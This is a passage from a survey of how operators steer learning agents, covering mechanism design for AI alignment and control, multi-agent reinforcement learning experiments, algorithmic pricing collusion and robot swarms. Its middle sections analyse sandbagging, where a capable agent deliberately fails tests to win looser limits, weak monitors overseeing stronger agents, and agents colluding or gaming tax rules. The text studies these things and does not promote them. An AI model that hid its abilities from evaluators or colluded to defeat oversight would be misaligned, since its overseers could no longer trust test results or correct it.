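A fixed total budget, however large, is not enough to steer the learners away from a bad equilibrium. In the proof, the learners leave that equilibrium only in rounds when the offered payments make it unattractive, and in those rounds they collect some of the operator's money. The money runs out after a limited number of rounds, and the learners return to the bad equilibrium. Their regret stays low throughout.

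The target also has to be an equilibrium without the payments. In the two-server example, an agent on the private server could cut its wait from 60 seconds to about 31 by joining the fifty agents on the shared one. Vanishing payments can't hold agents at an outcome they would gain by leaving, so the servers' operator needs a permanent charge.

Steering is harder in games with several moves if the operator sees only the moves that agents actually made. To reward a good choice without paying for it forever, the operator may have to attach the payment to a situation that rarely arises. The rarer the situation, the larger the payment must be, so no fixed limit on payments per round works for all such games. If the limit can grow with the length of the run, *T*, steering is possible, but the guarantee improves only as *T*^(−1/8).

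### Agents with unknown preferences and abilities

The steering operator knows the game and the outcome it wants. *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control* (Bergemann, Koh and Morris, 2026) instead starts from an AI agent whose preferences and abilities are both unknown. The agent's private *type* consists of the actions it can take, its preferences over outcomes, its beliefs about the world and how much it will be able to observe.

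The operator first commits to a rule. The agent reports its type, and the rule gives it a recommended plan and a reward for each action. The agent then observes something about the world and acts. The operator can prohibit an action by setting its reward to minus infinity. A "report" can be any earlier behaviour the operator takes into account, such as a test score or a record from a trial period.

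This differs from an auction in two ways. The agent acts as well as reports, so it can combine a lie with disobedience, for example by hiding a skill during testing and then using it. Some lies are also impossible, because an agent can fail a test on purpose but can't pass one that requires a skill it lacks.

The paper proves a *revelation principle* for this setting. If an operator can achieve an outcome in equilibrium with some rule of this kind, it can also achieve that outcome with a rule under which the agent reports honestly and follows the recommendation. The operator therefore needs to consider only rules that make honesty and obedience the agent's best choice.

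The next result says which behaviour such rules can produce. In the simplest case, the agent has one of two types, each can pass for the other, and neither learns anything new after reporting. Let *a*₁ and *a*₂ be the actions the operator wants from types 1 and 2, and let *U*₁ and *U*₂ be how much each type likes an action before rewards. Suitable rewards exist exactly when

$$U_1(a_1) + U_2(a_2) \ge U_1(a_2) + U_2(a_1)$$

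Rewards can make both types report honestly only if swapping their two actions would not make them better off in total. Otherwise, any extra payment for one report also attracts the other type. If only one type can imitate the other, this condition is unnecessary, because the operator can pay the potential imitator enough to be honest. The general version covers longer chains of imitation and agents that learn something before they act.

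Bergemann and colleagues apply this to *sandbagging*, or deliberate underperformance on tests. In their example, the right action is a number between 0 and 1. The agent sees this number but prefers to exceed it by a bias *b*, and the highest action it can take is its capability *c*. The operator can't see the number but can cap the agent's action. For a known bias, the best cap is the lower of 1 − *b* and *c*.

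Suppose that more capable agents are also more biased, with *b* = 0.4*c* − 0.1. An agent of capability 1 should get a cap of 0.7, and one of capability 0.8 should get 0.78. The stronger agent will underperform on the test to get the looser cap. The operator's best option is then to set one cap for everyone, so testing is useless. If more capable agents are instead less biased, the stronger ones should get looser caps and have no reason to hide their ability. The operator then does as well as if it knew every agent's type. The value of a capability test therefore depends on how capability and bias are related, which the test doesn't measure.

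When every agent is fully capable and only the bias is uncertain, the best cap is usually

$$1 - \sqrt{\bar b^{\,2} + \sigma^2}$$

where *b̄* is the average bias and σ² its variance in the operator's estimate. If the bias is certainly 0.3, the cap is 0.7. If it is equally likely to be 0.1 or 0.5, the average is the same but the cap falls to about 0.64.

### Using agents to discipline one another

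With several agents, an agent's type also includes its beliefs about the others, its beliefs about their beliefs, and so on. Bergemann and colleagues prove that the revelation principle still holds. They also show that the operator can make any feasible pattern of behaviour an equilibrium if rewards are free and unlimited and different types always hold different beliefs about the other agents.

The method scores each agent's report by how well it predicts the other agents' reports. In one example, two agents each receive a signal, high or low, and there are two equally likely states of the world. Both agents get the high signal in the first state, while one gets high and the other low in the second. The human wants both agents to take action 1 in the first state and action 0 in the second, but the agents always prefer action 1. An agent with a high signal believes its partner also has one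 with probability 2/3, while an agent with a low signal is certain that its partner's is high. Under the scoring rule, an agent whose partner is honest earns 2/9 more on average by reporting honestly than by lying. Scaling up the scores makes this advantage as large as necessary. The rewards also cancel the agents' preference for action 1 and rule out every action except the intended one.

But honesty is not the only equilibrium under these rewards. Suppose one agent always reports "high" and the other always reports "low", whatever they see. The first scores 1/9 and the second scores 1. If either switched alone, the first would score −1 and the second 7/9, so neither gains by changing. The reports contain no information, and the agents take the right action only half the time. Bergemann and colleagues require only that the wanted behaviour be one of the possible equilibria, and leave stronger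 guarantees, including guarantees against collusion, to future work.

Another of their schemes does have a unique equilibrium. Two agents have opposite biases, and the operator knows how the biases are related but not how large they are. The operator ties each agent's reward to the difference between their actions, which reveals the biases and lets the rewards correct for them. If the biases are 0.2 and −0.2, one setting of the scheme reduces each agent's error from 0.2 to 0.02, and other settings reduce it further. The scheme would fail if the biases varied independently, because the difference alone wouldn't be enough to determine both.

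The paper also considers a weak monitor that can see a stronger agent's bias but has a bias of its own. If the monitor can choose any reward, it makes the stronger agent do what the monitor wants, which harms the human. The paper proposes limiting the monitor to a restricted menu of rewards. If the monitor then misstates the stronger agent's bias, the reward it has chosen sometimes leads that agent to take an extreme action, and the monitor loses more from this than it gains from the lie. The operator needs to know only a limit on the monitor's bias.

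### When a new connection slows everyone down

In these schemes, the operator designs the rewards around how the agents will respond. Changing the structure without accounting for those responses can make every agent worse off, as the mathematician Dietrich Braess showed in 1968. In the standard example, 4,000 drivers travel from Start to End through either A or B. The roads from Start to A and from B to End are narrow and take *n*/100 minutes when *n* drivers use them. The roads from A to End and from Start to B are wide and always take 45 minutes. The drivers split evenly between the two routes, so each spends 20 + 45 = 65 minutes.

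The city now adds a road from A to B that takes no time. A narrow road takes at most 40 minutes, even with every driver on it, so it is always faster than a wide road. All 4,000 drivers go from Start to A, across to B and on to End, which takes 40 + 40 = 80 minutes. Going back to an old route would take a driver 85 minutes, so nobody switches.

A planner who could assign routes would never do worse with the extra road. The best assignment sends 500 drivers over it and 1,750 along each old route, and the average trip takes about 64.7 minutes. A toll on the new road that drivers treat as equal to 22.5 minutes produces the same split. Closing the road restores the 65-minute trip, but working out which roads to close is hard on a large network. Tim Roughgarden proved that, when delays grow linearly with traffic, no fast algorithm can guarantee a better worst-case result than leaving every road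 open, unless P = NP.

### When more information does harm

Jack Hirshleifer showed in 1971 that public information can also do harm, because news that arrives early can destroy insurance. Suppose two farmers know that one of their fields will flood, with equal chances for each. The dry field will yield 100 and the flooded one nothing. If they agree in advance to share the harvest, each is sure of 50. If a perfect forecast comes out before they agree, the farmer with the dry field refuses to share and keeps 100, and the other gets nothing. The average is still 50, since neither farmer can use the forecast to save any crops, but farmers who dislike risk would both have preferred no forecast.

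In a 2002 model by Stephen Morris and Hyun Song Shin, each agent wants its action to match an unknown quantity but also to be close to the other agents' actions. Each agent has a private estimate of the quantity, and all of them see the same public estimate. Because the public estimate also helps an agent guess what the others will do, agents give it more weight than its accuracy justifies, and any error in it affects them all.

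For example, suppose agents care three times as much about matching one another as about being right, and the public estimate is one-eighth as precise as each private one. (Precision is one divided by the variance of the error.) Agents would act most accurately if they gave the public estimate a weight of 1/9, but in equilibrium they give it 1/3. If the average squared error is 1 without the public estimate, adding the estimate raises the error to about 1.33. A weight of 1/9 would instead lower it to about 0.89. With these preferences, the public estimate reduces the error only if it is more than half as precise as each private one.

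The economist Lars Svensson argued in 2006 that this result mostly supports openness, because the harm requires public information to be much less precise than private information, which he considered unlikely for central banks. Welfare in the model also depends only on accuracy, because one agent's gains from coordination cancel another's losses. Public information looks better if the operator values coordination for its own sake.

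An operator that sets the rules itself may also do better by withholding some detail. *Information Design and Mechanism Design* (Bergemann, Heumann and Morris, 2026) shows that a designer who controls both the information and the allocation of goods always does best by pooling some values, so that the rule treats them alike.

### Predictable responses to incentives

Nearly all these results assume that agents respond to incentives in a predictable way. *Achieving Emergent Governance in Competitive Multi-Agent Systems* (Pernpeintner, 2020) criticises earlier work on governing agents for assuming that they will react to rewards and sanctions as intended. It proposes a governing program that watches what agents do, estimates how they choose, and changes their environment accordingly. Even this plan assumes that some incentive can influence the agents.

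The work on steering learners assumes the least about agents, requiring only that they do about as well over time as the best fixed strategy. But a language-model agent that is not retrained and remembers nothing of earlier rounds may fail to meet even this requirement by repeating the same low-payoff choice indefinitely. The peer-scoring scheme requires much more, because agents must hold particular beliefs about one another and act on them.

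Bergemann and colleagues say that an AI system's "preferences" may be just shorthand for consistent choices. They cite studies in which GPT models often passed standard consistency tests and larger models made more consistent choices. They acknowledge that measured preferences can depend on the prompt. A reward that works under one set of instructions may therefore fail under another.

Prohibitions depend less on what agents want if the operator can enforce them directly. For example, an agent can't call a tool that its software doesn't provide. But the operator still has to predict what the agent will do instead. Closing Braess's extra road helps because the drivers then divide evenly between the two old routes. If they all took the same route, the trip would take 85 minutes, longer than with the road open.

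## Experiments with agents that learn by trial and error

Researchers use simulations to test these theories on agents whose responses nobody has programmed in advance. They build a small simulated environment, let reinforcement-learning agents practise in it for thousands of rounds, and then repeat the process with a different reward or rule. Because the agents start untrained each time, researchers can trace any change in the group's behaviour to the new reward or rule.

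### The Harvest game

A standard test is the Harvest game, also called the commons game, which Perolat, Beattie and colleagues (2017), in *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation*, used to study shared resources such as fisheries. Agents move around a grid and earn one point for each apple they collect. An apple can grow back in the same place, but the chance depends on how many apples remain within two squares:

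| Apples left nearby | Chance of regrowth per step | Average wait if nothing nearby changes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | never regrows |
| 1 or 2 | 1% | 100 steps |
| 3 or 4 | 5% | 20 steps |
| 5 or more | 10% | 10 steps |

If agents take every apple in a patch, it stays bare until the game resets after 1,000 steps. The group does best if everyone leaves some apples, but if one agent leaves an apple, another may take it. Agents can also fire a beam that removes another agent from the game for 25 steps, though a hit earns no points.

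Perolat and colleagues define four measures of how the group is doing:

- *Efficiency* is the number of apples the whole group collects per step.
- *Equality* is 1 if all agents collect the same amount. If one of twelve agents collects everything, it is 1/12.
- *Sustainability* is the average step at which agents collect their apples. Steady harvesting over 1,000 steps gives about 500, while steady harvesting that exhausts the apples halfway through gives about 250.
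- *Peace* measures how much of the time agents are in play and not in a time-out.

If agent *i* collects *R*ᵢ apples and there are *N* agents, equality is

$$E = 1-\frac{\sum_i\sum_j |R_i-R_j|}{2N\sum_i R_i}$$

A single agent playing alone learned to harvest sustainably, but groups of agents that each learned independently did not. For about the first 900 episodes, the agents in these groups moved clumsily and apples stayed plentiful. Then they became good at finding apples and began to exhaust the supply about halfway through each episode. At the lowest point, the group collected less than half as many apples as when its agents had moved at random.

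After about 1,500 episodes, the harvest recovered and eventually rose slightly above its starting level because the agents had learned to shoot one another, not because they had learned restraint. The shooting kept several agents in time-out at any moment, so fewer were picking apples and the trees could recover. When the researchers disabled the beam, harvesting remained much less sustainable. An operator who looked only at efficiency would have called the final state a success and missed the steady fall in the peace measure.

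In another experiment, only one of twelve agents had the beam. It used the beam to keep the others out of a small territory, where it maintained a healthy stock of apples. It collected more than any other agent, while the others depleted the rest of the map. When every agent had a beam and walls made areas easy to defend, the first agent to learn to guard an area could take most of the apples for a long time. The layout of the map, a structural choice, therefore affected equality even though the agents and their rewards were the same.

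### Writing social feelings into the reward

An early directive remedy was to change what each agent wants. Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018), in *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, borrowed a formula that the economists Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt had proposed in 1999 to explain why people give up money to avoid unfair outcomes:

$$u_i = r_i - \frac{\alpha}{N-1}\sum_{j\neq i}\max(r_j-r_i,\,0) - \frac{\beta}{N-1}\sum_{j\neq i}\max(r_i-r_j,\,0)$$

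Here *r*ᵢ is the agent's own reward. The α term penalizes the agent for having less than others, which the paper compares to envy, and the β term penalizes it for having more, which the paper compares to guilt. Since agents rarely collect apples at the same moment, Hughes and colleagues applied the formula to running totals in which older rewards count for less over time.

Envy worked well in Harvest, even when only one of five agents had it. In this version of the game, an agent could give up 1 point to fine another agent 50. Suppose an envious agent is 10 points behind one neighbour and level with the other three. With α = 5, the best value the researchers found, its penalty is 5/4 × 10 = 12.5 points. Giving up 1 point to fine the neighbour removes that penalty. The envious agent therefore punishes overharvesting as it happens, and the others learn to avoid it. But the fines destroyed a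 huge part of the group's reward, so the agents picked many more apples than their final scores reflect.

Guilt helped only slightly in Harvest. It worked better in Cleanup, a related game in which apples grow only if some agents leave the orchard to clean a polluted river. In groups of five guilty agents, two did most of the cleaning. But most of the group had to feel guilt, because selfish agents could exploit the guilty ones. Envy did not help in Cleanup, since fining an agent for picking apples does not teach it to clean. The operator therefore had to know what kind of dilemma the agents faced before choosing a feeling to give them.

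### Learning the reward from whole episodes

In August 2026, Caftory, Zemach and colleagues (2026), in *Why Study Emergent Behavior When You Can Regulate It?*, proposed a method that does not require the operator to write such a formula. In Multi-Agent Reward Prediction, or MARP, the operator only has to say which of two whole episodes went better for the group. A neural network then works out what reward to give each agent at each step, which is a learned form of credit assignment. Training repeats the following loop:

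1. The agents play an episode, each acting only on what it can see.
2. A program scores the episode on a group measure such as efficiency and stores it. The store holds up to 5,000 episodes.
3. Each agent adjusts its own policy to earn more of the reward that the network currently predicts.
4. The network compares pairs of stored episodes and adjusts its predictions so that the rewards add up to more in the better episode.

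If the predicted rewards for episodes *x* and *y* add up to *s*ₓ and *s*ᵧ, the network treats the probability that *x* is better as

$$P(x \succ y) = \frac{e^{s_x}}{e^{s_x}+e^{s_y}}$$

With totals of 12 and 10, for example, this is 88 percent. If *y* in fact scored higher, training lowers the rewards for what agents did in *x* and raises them for what they did in *y*. Pairs with a bigger difference in score count for more.

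Caftory and colleagues tried two ways of making the comparison. The *joint-episode* variant adds up all the agents' predicted rewards and compares the totals. The *local-trajectory* variant compares one agent's record from each episode, but still uses the ranking of the whole episodes. An agent that showed restraint while the others stripped the orchard is therefore penalized along with them. Caftory and colleagues acknowledge that this makes the training signal noisier, but it helps that the agents learn from a shared reward network and end up behaving alike.

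The experiments used five agents in Harvest and five runs of each condition. Agents trained with PPO, a common reinforcement-learning algorithm, and rewarded only for their own apples overharvested and never recovered, even with longer training. Both MARP variants escaped overharvesting. The joint-episode network also learned part of the game's ecology without being given the regrowth rule. It predicted a lower reward for eating an apple with no others around it than for eating one with four neighbours. Differences among the situations tested were statistically significant (*F* > 15, *p* < 0.001). The local-trajectory network's predictions showed no such significant difference, but its agents did about as well on the group measures.

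The choice of measure still mattered. When the operator asked only for efficiency, equality steadily declined under the local-trajectory variant. When the score was efficiency multiplied by equality, both variants ended with high equality, although overharvesting first got worse in both. In every pair tested, including a second measure alongside efficiency raised that measure without lowering efficiency.

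Caftory and colleagues call MARP a proof of concept in one environment, and the evidence supports only that. A program ranked the episodes perfectly, whereas human judges would disagree and make mistakes. The agents all had the same abilities. The main comparison was with agents rewarded only for their own apples, so it does not show whether MARP beats simpler remedies, such as rewarding every agent with the group's score. MARP also works only if the operator can train all the agents.

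### A planner that learns to tax

*The AI Economist* (Zheng, Trott and colleagues, 2021) describes the best-known structural experiment, a simulated economy in which agents gather wood and stone, trade them for coins and earn coins by building houses. Skilled builders earn more per house. Agents are rewarded for coins and penalized for work, and each extra coin adds less reward the more coins an agent has. A separate learning program, the planner, sets income-tax rates at the start of each of ten simulated years, and all agents receive an equal share of the revenue. The planner has data on trades but not on each agent's skill.

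Training the agents and the planner at the same time is difficult because a tax's effect depends on how agents respond, and the early responses of agents that have not yet adapted are misleading. Zheng and colleagues therefore introduced labour costs and taxes gradually and began with nearly random tax rates. The agents learned to cope with many different tax schedules before the planner began searching for a good one.

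They compared the result with a formula that the economist Emmanuel Saez published in 2001, which calculates tax rates from the distribution of incomes and how strongly people's incomes respond to tax. In a simple economy where agents make only one decision and don't affect one another, the planner found almost the same rates as the formula, which is the right answer there. In the trading economy, it did better:

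| Measure of welfare | Gain over Saez, 4 agents | Gain over Saez, 10 agents |
|---|---|---|
| Average utility, weighted towards low earners | over 8% | 2% |
| Equality × productivity | over 12% | 8.6% |

The formula did worse partly because it assumes that one agent's response to tax does not affect another's income. In the simulation, a higher tax on the best builder led it to buy less wood and stone, which lowered prices and hurt the poorer gatherers. The comparison was also fairly generous to the formula, because the researchers tried many values for the responsiveness of income and used the ones that gave the best results. These were around 3 in the four-agent economy, whereas an estimate from observed incomes and taxes would have been about 0.87.

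High-earning agents also learned to game the tax by moving income between years so that more of it fell into low-tax brackets. This worked because the planner's highest rates applied to middle incomes, with lower rates on either side. A simplified schedule might tax income between 40 and 160 coins at 50 percent and leave the rest untaxed. An agent that earns 120 coins every year then pays 40 a year, or 80 over two years. If it instead earns 40 one year and 200 the next, it pays nothing the first year and 60 the second. The researchers saw no such gaming under a schedule modelled on US federal income tax, where rates only rise with income and uneven earnings can never reduce the total. Even with the gaming, the planner's schedule produced higher welfare.

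Zheng and colleagues say their results are not ready for use as real policy. Caftory and colleagues report that later work applied the approach to pandemic policy and subsidies. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) cautions that the planner's advantage depends on how welfare is measured and on agents responding only in ways the model includes. The simulated workers could not, for instance, hide income or leave the country.

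### Contracts between learners

An operator can let agents agree on payments and make the agreements binding, instead of setting the payments itself. Christoffersen, Haupt and Hadfield-Menell (2022), in *Get It in Writing*, illustrate this with the Prisoner's Dilemma. Two agents each choose to cooperate or defect. They lose 1 each if both cooperate and 2 each if both defect. If only one defects, it loses nothing and the other loses 3. Defecting is better for each agent whatever the other does, so both defect.

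Now suppose the two agents can first sign a contract under which a defector pays the other agent 1.5. If the other agent cooperates, an agent then loses 1 by cooperating and 1.5 by defecting, where before it lost nothing by defecting. If the other agent defects, it loses 1.5 by cooperating and 2 by defecting. Both agents therefore cooperate, and both have reason to sign because each loses 1 instead of 2.

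The paper proves that if contracts can depend on everything that happens, and one agent makes a take-it-or-leave-it offer, every equilibrium without empty threats gives the group the best possible total. But the proposer can keep the whole gain. In the example, it could charge a signing fee of 1. The other agent would then lose 2 with or without the contract, and the proposer would lose nothing. Letting more than one agent propose contracts doesn't solve this, because the best total is then no longer guaranteed.

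In the Harvest experiment, the contract made an agent pay the other agents if it took an apple with fewer than four other apples nearby. The agents chose the size of the payment. The joint-episode version of MARP learned to reward the same behaviour less, but here the researchers had to identify the behaviour themselves and write it into the contract.

Ordinary reinforcement learning had trouble with contracts in Harvest and Cleanup, because agents had to judge offers before they knew how to behave under them. Christoffersen and colleagues therefore spent most of the training on randomly chosen contracts, then froze the agents' behaviour under each contract and trained them only to propose, accept and reject contracts. In nearly all the tests in the more complex games, with two, four or eight agents, groups with contracts did at least as well as a single central controller trained to maximise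 the total reward. The exception was Harvest with two agents, where selfish agents without contracts did best. The map had so much room that the two agents hardly affected each other, so there was no dilemma for a contract to solve.

The agents cannot break these contracts because the simulator changes their rewards directly. An operator of real agents would have to detect violations and collect the payments.

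### Pricing algorithms that learn to keep prices high

In the games so far, the operator wants the agents to cooperate. In a market, it may want the opposite. Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, let simple pricing algorithms compete repeatedly in a simulated market. They used Q-learning, in which a seller keeps a table of how much profit it expects from each price *a* after each recent history of prices *s*. After every round, it updates one entry:

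$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,Q(s,a) + \alpha\left[\pi + \delta \max_{a'} Q(s',a')\right]$$

Here π is the profit the seller just made, *s*′ is the new price history, α controls how fast the seller learns, and δ controls how much it values future profit. The seller usually picks the price with the highest entry and sometimes tries another at random.

The algorithms consistently learned to charge well above the competitive price, though somewhat below what a monopolist would charge. Nobody had told them to collude, and they could not communicate. If one cut its price, the other responded with low prices for a while, and both then gradually returned to the high price. This response can make undercutting unprofitable. Suppose each seller earns 10 per round at the high price, and one can earn 14 for a single round by undercutting. If both then earn only 6 per round for three rounds, the undercutter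 gains 4 but loses 12. Collusion weakened as the number of sellers rose but remained substantial with three or four. It also persisted when the sellers differed from one another and when the market changed randomly.

One objection is that high prices may just be a sign of poor learning. In a 2008 study by Ludo Waltman and Uzay Kaymak, algorithms restricted output even more when they had no memory of past actions, and sellers without memory can't punish anyone. Calvano and colleagues answer that their sellers' punishments made high prices profitable to maintain, so the sellers were not simply failing to find a better strategy. In 2021, John Asker, Chaim Fershtman and Ariel Pakes analysed a different set of algorithms. Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues replied in *Algorithmic Collusion*. They attribute the difference to how the algorithms explore, and maintain that algorithms that explore at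 random learn genuine collusion.

A more practical objection is that the algorithms needed hundreds of thousands of rounds to settle. At one price change an hour, even 100,000 rounds would take more than 11 years. Calvano and colleagues note that prices began to rise much earlier, but they accept that the time scale is an open issue.

In *Algorithmic Collusion of Pricing and Advertising on E-commerce Platforms*, a 2025 simulation study, sellers' algorithms set prices and bid for advertising, and average prices could be lower when algorithm use was high. Algorithms that don't learn can also lead to high prices. In *Rule-Based Pricing Algorithms and Market Outcomes*, Hillenbrand, Normann and colleagues (2026) had people build fixed pricing rules on a dashboard like those in commercial tools. They tested design features including warnings about price wars, ready-made strategies and advice from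 a language model. Most of the features raised market prices, with people starting at higher prices and designing more cooperative rules.

### Marketplace rules that restore competition

The operator of an online marketplace usually can't rewrite its sellers' algorithms, but it decides which products shoppers see. In *Platform Design When Sellers Use Pricing Algorithms*, Johnson, Rhodes and Wildenbeest (2023) studied rules that give sellers more exposure when they cut their prices. In theory, such rules can help consumers a great deal even if sellers are infinitely patient and want to collude, and the platform needs little information to apply them.

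Johnson and colleagues' simulations with learning algorithms gave less support to simple rules. If a platform shows only the cheapest seller in each round, two sellers can keep prices high by taking turns at being slightly cheaper, so that each serves the whole market half the time. The simulations suggested that large gains may require rules that take account of past behaviour and do not treat sellers neutrally. Such a rule might keep favouring a seller that has cut its price until a rival beats it by a clear margin. Rules of this kind disrupted turn-taking and led to low prices. However, two sellers charging the same price may get different treatment, which a platform might find hard to defend.

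Later researchers tried having the platform learn its rule. *Learning to Mitigate AI Collusion on Economic Platforms* (2022) treats the platform as a leader that commits to a rule and the sellers as followers that adapt to it. *Stackelberg POMDP* (2022) also requires one rule to work whether sellers' costs are high or low. To evaluate a rule, the researchers train two Q-learning sellers under it and then freeze their behaviour. A real platform could do this only if it had a good model of how its sellers learn.

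Giving sellers more information seems to do little. In the 2025 advertising simulations, telling the algorithms more about bids barely changed the platform's revenue or the sellers' profits, and it slightly increased collusion. The study suggests that platforms consider more direct incentives.

### How far simulated results carry

Calvano and colleagues' simulated markets show that algorithms can collude without communicating or being instructed to. The simulations are much weaker evidence of how often this happens among sellers with different software, more products and customers who change their minds.

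The outcome of the same game can depend on the learning algorithm. Perolat and colleagues trained agents with deep Q-learning, and the agents eventually recovered from overharvesting. Caftory and colleagues reproduced that recovery in a single run, but their PPO agents never recovered. They suggest that PPO learns only from recent behaviour, so once every agent is greedy, it has no examples of anything better. An operator who tested only one of these algorithms would have reached the wrong conclusion about the other.

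People may respond differently from simulated agents. *The AI Economist* (2020), an earlier paper from the tax project, reported that a learned tax improved the trade-off between equality and productivity by 16 percent over standard policies in simulation. With human participants recruited online, a learned tax achieved only about as good a trade-off as the Saez formula, although welfare weighted towards low earners was higher.

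Training time also matters more outside a simulator. The tax experiment used a billion training samples, and the researchers could discard everything that happened before the agents had adapted. If a population learned while it worked, real users would suffer the poor results of that period. In Harvest, the worst harvests came after the agents had become competent.

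## Experiments with robot swarms

A *robot swarm* is a group of robots, usually identical, that have no central controller and act only on what each can sense nearby. According to *Generative adversarial imitation learning for robot swarms* (Kraus and Kuckling, 2026), the main difficulty in designing a swarm is that the operator wants a result from the whole group but can program only the individual robots. The result depends on their interactions, which are often unpredictable. Engineers have either worked out the robots' rules by hand or had computers search for them. Another proposal is to leave a group's rules unchanged and add a member that the operator controls.

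### A thousand robots that form a shape

In 2014, a team at Harvard programmed 1,024 small robots called Kilobots to arrange themselves into shapes. Only a few earlier swarms had exceeded a hundred robots, according to the Wyss Institute's *A self organizing thousand robot swarm*. A Kilobot uses two vibration motors to slide across a table and exchanges infrared messages with robots up to 10 cm away, about three times its width. It can use the signal's strength to estimate a neighbour's distance, but not its direction.

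Every robot gets the same program, which includes a picture of the target shape. The robots start in a tightly packed crowd, and a person places four "seed" robots beside it to mark where the shape should begin. The process then works as follows:

1. The seeds send out a number that increases by one each time a robot passes it on, so each robot learns roughly how far it is from the seeds.
2. By comparing numbers with its neighbours, a robot works out whether it is on the outer edge of the crowd. Robots on the edge set off at random times to avoid congestion.
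3. A moving robot follows the edge of the crowd until it reaches the seeds.
4. It calculates its position from its distances to at least three stationary robots that already know theirs.
5. Once inside the shape, it keeps moving until it is about to leave the shape again or comes close to a stationary robot with the same number. It then stops for good, and later arrivals can use it as a reference point.

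For example, suppose a robot is 5 cm from a neighbour at (0, 0) and 5 cm from another at (6, 0). It must be at (3, 4) or (3, −4). If it is also 4 cm from a third neighbour at (3, 8), it must be at (3, 4).

The team proved that, with some restrictions, these rules produce any shape without holes. The full swarm formed two shapes, each in about 12 hours, and 11 trials with smaller groups also succeeded. Nobody had to recharge, reprogram or rescue a robot during any trial.

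The proof covers idealised robots, but real ones jam, drift and push one another. Suppose a robot has a 1 in 10,000 chance of jamming in any hour. Ten robots working for 12 hours would have a jam about once in 83 runs, but 1,024 robots would average more than one jam per run. A jammed robot can block all the robots behind it. The team therefore had the robots monitor one another. A jammed robot can't sense its fault directly, but it can infer it when its distances to its neighbours stop changing as they should. It can then restart its motors or signal the others to go around it. A robot that has been pushed out of place can detect this in a similar way and recalculate its position.

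The program also specifies only the outline of the shape, not where each robot goes, so small errors cause gaps or warping without stopping the assembly. The swarm still behaved in ways that idealised models don't predict. Traffic jams formed behind slow robots, and moving robots knocked stationary ones out of line, which created sharp edges that caused more collisions.

### Turning a building plan into traffic rules

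The Kilobots' operator supplies a picture and a general program. In the TERMES project, a compiler first turns the operator's design into rules for that particular building. *Designing Collective Behavior in a Termite-Inspired Robot Construction Team* (Werfel, Petersen and Nagpal, 2014) describes the project's robots, which carry foam bricks and climb the structure as they build it. The compiler produces a map that gives the final height of each stack of bricks and a one-way direction of travel between neighbouring stacks.

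The map is a kind of social law, like the rule that robots keep to one side of a path. It restricts where robots may travel and build, but doesn't assign any robot a brick, a route or a place in a sequence. The operator's specification is directive, because it fixes the finished building exactly, but the map's restrictions are a structural way of achieving it. The same map works for any number of robots.

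A robot may add a brick to a stack only if the stack is below its final height. Each stack just before it on the map must also be taller or already finished. Each stack just after it must be the same height, unless the design has a drop there that robots never cross.

In one example, three stacks in a row need final heights of 1, 2 and 1 bricks, and the first is already finished. A robot puts one brick on the middle site. The next robot can't add the second brick yet, because the third site is still empty and a robot can't climb down a drop of two bricks. So it builds the third stack, and a later robot finishes the middle one. The robots don't communicate about this order, because each can see from the adjacent stacks what to do next.

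Werfel and colleagues prove that robots following these rules always finish the building and never block one another. Finding a map can take exponential time in the worst case, but it appears to be much quicker for typical designs. Some designs have no valid map.

The hardware was less reliable. In one test, a single robot built a three-brick staircase ten times in four hours:

| Action | Attempts | Failures |
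|---|---|---|
| Pick up a brick | 36 | 0 |
| Attach a brick | 30 | 3 |
| Notice the entry point | 41 | 5 |
| Line up on top of a brick | 342 | 1 |
| Turn 90 degrees on a brick | 240 | 4 |
| Detect the edge of a brick | 36 | 2 |

When the robot missed the entry point, it only had to make another lap. But the researchers had to reset it six times, or once for every five bricks, for reasons that included dust on a sensor and a fall from the structure. They also corrected minor errors by hand. Three robots working together did better in two filmed runs, picking up and attaching 25 bricks in 54 minutes without an error.

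The Wyss Institute's *Robotic construction crew needs no foreman* emphasises that if one robot breaks or leaves, the others can carry on. This is true when a robot leaves, because no robot depends on a particular partner. But a robot that breaks down on a one-way path can block the robots behind it, and Werfel and colleagues list complete breakdowns among the serious failures that a full-scale system would still need a way to handle.

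### Letting a computer search for the rules

Hand-written rules with proofs exist only for some tasks. In automatic design, the operator defines a score for the group's performance, and an optimiser tries many control programs in simulation and keeps the best. That program must then work on physical robots despite the *reality gap*, the difference between the simulator and the physical world.

Hasselmann, Ligot and colleagues (2021), in *Empirical assessment and comparison of neuro-evolutionary methods for the automatic off-line design*, measured how much this reduces performance. They gave several design methods the same simulator and the same five tasks, such as foraging or gathering in one place, for 20 small wheeled robots. Most of the methods evolved neural networks, which turn sensor readings directly into motor commands. Another, called Chocolate, could only combine ready-made behaviours,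 such as "stop" or "move towards the light", and adjust their settings. For comparison, they also included robots that wandered at random. Each method designed ten control programs per task.

In simulation, the neural networks performed far better than random wandering and sometimes better than Chocolate. On real robots, they were only marginally better than random wandering. Chocolate lost much less performance and significantly outperformed every neural-network method. The more advanced ways of evolving networks had no relevant advantage over the most basic one.

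The networks had adapted too closely to details of the simulator. Simulated robots slid along walls and past one another, for example, while real ones got stuck and formed clusters. The real robots also differed slightly from one another, which disrupted their coordinated movement. A poor simulator can't fully explain these losses, because the wandering robots performed about equally well in simulation and in reality. As in planning, a powerful search had favoured programs with inflated scores. Hasselmann and colleagues had already taken the standard precautions of adding noise to the simulation and varying the starting conditions. Chocolate probably did better because it had fewer ways to exploit the simulator.

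Another remedy, described in *Discovery and Deployment of Emergent Robot Swarm Behaviors via Representation Learning* (2025), is to make the simulated robots deliberately less capable than the real ones. The designers measure what the real robots can do and exaggerate hard-to-model effects, such as collisions, so that a behaviour has to work in simulation under worse conditions than it is likely to meet in reality.

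Kraus and Kuckling replace the score with demonstrations. A person steers a simulated swarm by giving selected robots simple commands, or by placing "beacons" that change the behaviour of any robot that enters them. A neural network learns to distinguish these demonstrations from the behaviour of the swarm being trained, and the robots' control program earns reward when the network classifies its behaviour as a demonstration. This avoids having to write a score, which is easy to get wrong. As printed, the paper's own score for moving at a target speed rises as the robots get further from that speed, probably because a minus sign is missing.

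The demonstrated behaviours remained recognisable on three real robots, and performance was comparable to that in simulation. However, the tasks were basic, and other methods can already handle them. The real robots also had a safety layer that took over when a collision was likely, which may have prevented some of the clustering that Hasselmann and colleagues saw.

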